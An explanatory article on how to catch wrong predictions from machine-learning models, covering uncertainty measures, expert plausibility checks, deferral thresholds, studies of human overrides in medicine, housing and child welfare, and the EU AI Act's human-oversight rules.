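Training many large networks takes a lot of computing, so builders often use methods that need only one. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these on 1,375 prediction tasks with unfamiliar materials. The first runs the same network 50 times with random units switched off and measures the spread of its predictions. The second trains the network to estimate its own uncertainty, and the third combines the two. The table shows the lowest and highest rank correlations between estimated uncertainty and actual error across six datasets.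 A correlation of 1 would mean that the most uncertain predictions were always the worst.

| Measure of uncertainty | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Spread with random units switched off | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Network's own estimate | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Both combined | 0.15 | 0.43 |

The combined measure was best on four of the six datasets. But even at its highest correlation, many predictions that look safe have large errors. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tested ensembles of separately trained networks, which might do better.

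### Limits set by experts

Distance and disagreement depend on the training data. An expert can also reject a prediction because it contradicts something the field already knows.

| Limit | What software checks | A prediction that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation law | Whether the predicted quantities add up | 50 mm of rain falls on a river basin, and the model predicts 20 mm of evaporation, 45 mm of runoff and no change in stored water |
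| Physiological range | Whether a living patient could have the value | A blood oxygen saturation of 104% |
| Known sign of effect | Whether the prediction moves the right way when one input changes | The risk of kidney injury falls when creatinine rises and all else stays the same |

Software can check the sign of an input's effect by changing that input in the case at hand and running the model again, so the check works without known outcomes and on opaque models too.

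Chemists also check predictions against what they know about mechanisms. Some compounds cause skin allergies by binding to proteins. If a model predicts that a compound won't cause an allergy, but chemists know or expect that it binds to proteins, the OECD asks for an explanation before anyone relies on the prediction. The OECD also advises caution when a model that searches molecules for harmful fragments finds none. The compound may be harmless, or it may contain a harmful fragment that the training data didn't cover.

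Such limits reject only predictions that are impossible or hard to believe, so plausible errors still get through, as they did with the climate networks built to conserve mass and energy. Limits can also go out of date. An agronomist who rejects any corn yield forecast above the highest yield on record will reject correct forecasts as varieties improve.

### Ordinary cases with wrong predictions

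No distance measure would flag a pneumonia patient with asthma, because the training data included many such patients. Separately trained models would all predict a low risk, since they would have learned the same pattern from the same hospitals. A range check would also miss the error, because the predicted risk would be within the possible range. Showing the doctor the most similar past patients could be falsely reassuring, because most of them survived in intensive care. A rule that asthma must never lower the predicted risk would catch the error, but only if a clinician had thought to write it.

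Checks for unfamiliar inputs also miss any change in P(Y|X) that leaves the inputs looking familiar, such as the arrival of COVID-19 vaccines when a model doesn't receive vaccination status.

### Passing flagged cases to an expert

*Deferral* means handing a case to a person instead of acting on the model's prediction. In the procedure OECD describes, assessors should normally drop the prediction for a compound clearly outside the domain, unless there is a good reason to keep it, such as needing a number when no laboratory test is possible. If the compound is near the boundary, they look more closely at whether the prediction is reliable.

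The most useful evidence is how accurately the model predicted similar compounds with known measurements, preferably ones it didn't train on. Good results on these compounds can justify accepting a prediction even for a compound outside the model's formal domain, for example when chemists have tested similar compounds since the model was built. The OECD expects evaluating this evidence to be the hardest part of an assessment and says it requires expert judgement. Some software lists the similar compounds, their measured values and the model's errors.

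Someone also has to choose the threshold for a flag. In one of their tests, Schultz and colleagues used equal numbers of metal combinations that they considered chemically similar to the training data and combinations that they considered too different, such as those based on noble gases. They report results for a lenient and a cautious cut-off, which work out as follows for 1,000 cases:

| Cut-off | Familiar cases accepted | Unfamiliar cases accepted | Cases sent to an expert |
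|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 400 of 500 | 225 of 500 | 375 |
| Cautious | 100 of 500 | 5 of 500 | 895 |

The cautious cut-off keeps out 220 more unfamiliar cases but requires 520 more reviews. If every unfamiliar case that gets through does harm, and experts make no mistakes, the cautious cut-off is worthwhile when the harm from one such case outweighs the effort of about 2.4 reviews. If only a tenth of the cases are unfamiliar, it keeps out 44 more of them and requires 584 more reviews, so the harm has to outweigh the effort of about 13 reviews. A threshold that suits a laboratory exploring new materials could therefore create more reviews than a hospital can handle if its patients rarely differ from those in the training data.

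Experts do make mistakes, so deferral is worthwhile only if

(model's error rate − expert's error rate) × cost of an error > cost of a review

where both error rates are for the flagged cases. Suppose the model is wrong in 30% of them and an error costs as much as ten reviews. A chemist who can settle the question with a nearly infallible laboratory test saves the equivalent of about three reviews for each one carried out. A doctor who has only the same measurements as the model, and is wrong in 25% of the flagged cases, saves half a review for each one.

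## Do experts notice and correct bad predictions in practice?

Sending a doubtful case to an expert helps only if the expert then decides better than the model would have. In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl described a case where a person clearly would. A formula predicts, from facts such as a professor's age and field, that he has a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Someone who has just heard that the professor broke his leg should ignore the formula, because the professor will probably stay at home. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, since few professors in its data would have had one.

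In 1954 Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared formulas with the informal judgement of clinicians, and the formulas did at least as well in every study. He did not conclude that people should override formulas often. By the time of a later preface to his book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, there were 136 such studies, and no more than 5% favoured the clinicians.

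People still tend to override predictions too often. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites experiments in which people overrode highly reliable predictions, or knowingly gave up accuracy for some control over the output. Most facts people add are also weaker evidence than a broken leg. Suppose tired professors still go to the cinema 70% of the time, and a colleague notices that the professor looks tired. She has relevant information that the formula lacks, but if she predicts that he will stay at home, she will be wrong 70% of the time.

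### What overrides have to achieve

Let e be the share of cases in which the model is wrong, c the share of those errors that the expert corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that the expert wrongly overrides. Accuracy then changes by

e × c − (1 − e) × w

| Model's error rate | Errors corrected | Correct outputs overridden | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 8 − 4.5 = +3.5 points |
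| 10% | 80% | 10% | 8 − 9 = −1 point |
| 30% | 80% | 10% | 24 − 7 = +17 points |

The expert in the second row corrects four-fifths of the model's errors but still makes the decisions slightly worse, because she also overrides some correct outputs, and the model produces nine times as many of those as errors. Her corrections and mistakes would cancel out if she overrode 8.9% of the correct outputs.

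The third row shows the same expert after a distribution shift has tripled the model's error rate. Her habits haven't changed, but her overrides now add 17 points. If they lose one point in a normal month and gain 17 in a bad one, they are worthwhile as long as more than one month in 18 is bad.

These sums weight all mistakes equally. If accepting one of the model's errors does three times as much harm as spoiling a correct output, the expert in the second row prevents more harm than they cause, even in normal months, since 3 × 8 is more than 9.

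*Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, lowers c. It can lead people to act on a wrong output, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. *Algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a system's outputs after seeing it make mistakes, raises w.

### When seeing the model's workings gets in the way

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more errors when they can see how a model works. Its four experiments involved 3,800 people recruited online, who were not property experts. They estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. In the first experiment, some people saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups.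 Everyone could see eight facts about each apartment, but some were given a model that used all eight and others a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area.

The apartment-pricing model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however many bedrooms there were. This worked for ordinary apartments but made the price far too high for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Among the 1,250 people in the first experiment, those who saw the model's coefficients stayed closer to this bad prediction than those who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices scaled down to a tenth, had the same result.

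Another apartment had one bedroom, two bathrooms and a known selling price. People who had no model came closest to that price, and those who saw the model's coefficients did worse than those who saw only its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, the model alone was the most accurate, followed by people with its help and then people without it. So participants changed predictions they should have left alone and didn't correct the bad ones enough.

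Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients gave people so much to read that they overlooked the strange number of bathrooms. They ran two more experiments to find out more:

- A group of 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned anything about the model, then had a chance to revise their estimates. Seeing the coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting the bad predictions.
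- Another 800 people took part in a test of warnings. About half saw a message on the odd apartments, which pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. The warning moved people further from the model's inflated prices, and among those who saw it, the coefficients made no significant difference.

The second result supports the researchers' explanation. It also suggests that automatic flags could be useful if they identify what is unusual about the case.

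Inspecting a model before deployment can still reveal where it may fail. The researchers saw from the coefficients that a fixed price per bathroom would go wrong, and they designed the odd apartments around that flaw. They were looking for weaknesses, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another.

### Clinicians with a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

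Each clinician was asked to judge two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of what had influenced the predictions. The accuracies in the table are the clinicians' starting accuracy of 73.0% plus the reported changes.

| Predictions shown | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
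|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave patients a high likelihood of pneumonia if they were 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted areas outside the lungs, such as bones whose low density reveals a patient's age. A clinician who understood this could have rejected the prediction, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

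The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the study can't rule out a useful effect. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, which gave them little opportunity to notice a pattern.

Without heatmaps, a standard prediction raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 points and a biased one lowered it by 11.3. With effects of that size, the clinicians would have been more accurate without the model if more than roughly a fifth of its predictions were biased like this.

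A more recent result also casts doubt on the value of heatmaps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. The review counts this study among the few with a low risk of bias, but the study measured overall accuracy, not how often the surgeons caught the AI's errors.

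### Call workers who could check the records

A software fault in Pennsylvania led to a more encouraging result. In August 2016, Allegheny County gave its child-welfare hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20, much like the one whose features confused social workers. The score came from two models, one of which predicted whether the authorities would later remove a child from home. If that model gave a child 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation.

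The fault sometimes replaced facts about the family with zeros, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All those labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
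| Score of 11–15 shown, and too low | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 shown, and not too low | about 30% |

Workers were particularly good at spotting families whose scores were too low. When the correct score would have triggered the mandatory label, they investigated at about the same rate regardless of the score they saw. These investigations seem to have been warranted. Among investigated families with scores of 11 to 15, the agency offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

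They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Outside the highest range, they investigated these families about as often as those with correct scores. Even with the mandatory label, they followed more than half of the mistaken scores, although some of those families may have needed an investigation for other reasons.

The figures don't prove that workers noticed the errors, because workers who ignored the score and relied on the call and the family's records would also have seemed to correct it. But the workers did pay some attention to the score, since the share of reports investigated among those that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards, while the overall share stayed at around 45%.

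This error was also easier to catch than a spurious correlation would have been. The model received the wrong facts, but workers could still look up the right ones in the county's records. If the model had learned a misleading pattern from accurate records, checking those records might not have revealed anything wrong.

### Errors that experts share with the model

*Exploring the Role of Domain Experts in Characterizing and Mitigating Machine Learning Errors* (Hoogland, Schuur and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where road inspectors in the Netherlands and a model rely on similar clues. The researchers worked with the Dutch transport inspectorate on a random forest that predicts which vehicles are breaking the law. They focused on *high-confidence errors*, where the model is wrong but its score is far from the borderline.

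Three inspectors looked at eight vehicles, five of which the model had got wrong with high confidence. They were to give their own assessment first, then see the model's prediction and how much each feature had contributed to it. They agreed with all eight predictions, including the five wrong ones.

Hoogland and colleagues see this partly as good news, because the errors did not damage the inspectors' trust. They argue that a vehicle can be risky even if one inspection finds nothing wrong, and that a later one might find a violation. This is possible, but the same result would occur if the inspectors and the model shared a mistaken idea of what a risky vehicle looks like. The inspectorate trained the model on its own past inspections, so the model may have learned some of the inspectors' habits. The study included only three people and eight vehicles, which is too few to show which explanation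 is right.

The inspectors were more useful earlier on. In one session, seven of them explained that violations are more common with certain types of freight and vehicle, and on certain days. In another, four helped establish that the model needed more information about maintenance and overloading. Changing the features accordingly improved the model slightly and reduced its overfitting to biased historical data. The inspectors also said they learn a lot from a vehicle's appearance at the roadside, which is hard to record as data. In an office, with only a photograph, they had lost some of this advantage over the model.

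### Why the results differ

Expertise alone doesn't explain who catches errors. The clinicians and inspectors often accepted bad predictions in their own fields. People with no special knowledge of property corrected more of the model's mistake after they saw a message about the bathrooms.

Having clear evidence against the prediction seems to matter more. The call workers could listen to the caller and open the family's file. The clinicians had plenty of information too, but it was ambiguous. They were wrong about a quarter of the time even without AI, and pneumonia is a believable diagnosis for an 80-year-old who is struggling to breathe.

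De-Arteaga and colleagues also point to the workers' training, which predated the score, and to the time they had to read the records. New staff who have always had a score may not develop the same skill. Earlier research found that people rely more on automated advice under time pressure and in complex tasks, but none of the four studies varied the time available, so they can't show how much it mattered.

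The type of task may also matter. Research on automation bias has mostly studied diagnosis and aircraft cockpits, where people could in principle find the right answer, while research on algorithm aversion has mostly studied forecasts of what people will do, which are always uncertain. The child-welfare score is such a forecast, so its users may have been readier to disagree with it than the clinicians were to disagree with a diagnosis.

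The call workers saw no explanation of the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that listing the model's inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but might also have led workers to think they didn't need to open the file. The apartment experiments give reason to worry about the second effect.

Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the model's prediction appears to have helped with the apartments, but the inspectors also gave theirs first and still agreed with every error. This procedure can keep the prediction from influencing someone's first impression, but it can't help if that impression is wrong in the same way.

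### When the model is better than the doctor

Overriding a model is harder to justify when it is much more accurate than the person checking it. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system simulates a panel of clinical experts. It decides what to ask about a patient and which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as the results come in.

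According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right 83% of the time on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians who could use reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

The study didn't test physicians who could override the system, but the override formula gives an idea of what they would need to achieve. The table assumes that physicians are as accurate on the cases the AI gets wrong as on the others. This probably overestimates physicians, because a case the AI gets wrong is likely to be hard for them too.

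| | Hard journal cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 83% | 80% |
| Physician alone | 36% | 47% |
| Most that a physician's corrections could add | 6 points | 9 points |
| Loss from replacing every correct AI diagnosis that the physician disagrees with | 53 points | 42 points |
| Share of correct AI diagnoses overridden at which the gain disappears | 7% | 12% |

On the hard cases, physicians would disagree with 64% of the AI's correct diagnoses but would have to override no more than 7% of them. They would therefore have to accept about nine in ten of the correct diagnoses they thought were wrong, while still overriding every error they could correct. A physician can't do this by trusting her own diagnosis whenever it differs from the AI's.

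The gap could be smaller in a hospital. Park (2026) reports in the Korean news site iNews24 that critics say such difficult cases normally go to specialists or teams, not to generalists working alone. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not show what would happen to patients. Microsoft is working on a study of real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital whose 2008 change of software broke the older models.

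The simulation also used written cases, which gave physicians little chance to know something relevant that the system didn't. At the bedside, a physician may know that the patient took a fever-reducing drug an hour before the nurse measured his temperature, or that the laboratory changed its test that morning. If the system asks questions, she can add the missing fact and see whether the diagnosis changes, so she may not need to override it.

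Her judgement becomes more valuable if conditions change in ways the AI can't handle. Suppose a new disease cuts the AI's accuracy on hard cases from 83% to 40%, while hers stays at 36%. She could then override up to 54% of its correct diagnoses before her corrections stopped being worthwhile. But it is hard to know that the AI's accuracy has fallen, because someone has to keep comparing its diagnoses with confirmed outcomes.

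### What European law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, a legal category for uses that could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* says that providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

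1. understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
2. remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
5. interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

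These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July. The trade body Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

Article 14 lets overseers override outputs but doesn't specify how many errors they should catch or how many correct outputs they may wrongly change. It mentions interpretation tools as a way to help people understand the output, and these include the kind of heatmaps that failed to protect clinicians from a biased model. It addresses automation bias by making people aware of it. The warning that helped in the apartment experiments was about a specific unusual case, not about people's general tendency to rely too much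 on computers.

In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can add an override button and explain the risk in the manual, but the hospital or agency that uses the system decides how many cases each person has to check and whether they have time to open the records.
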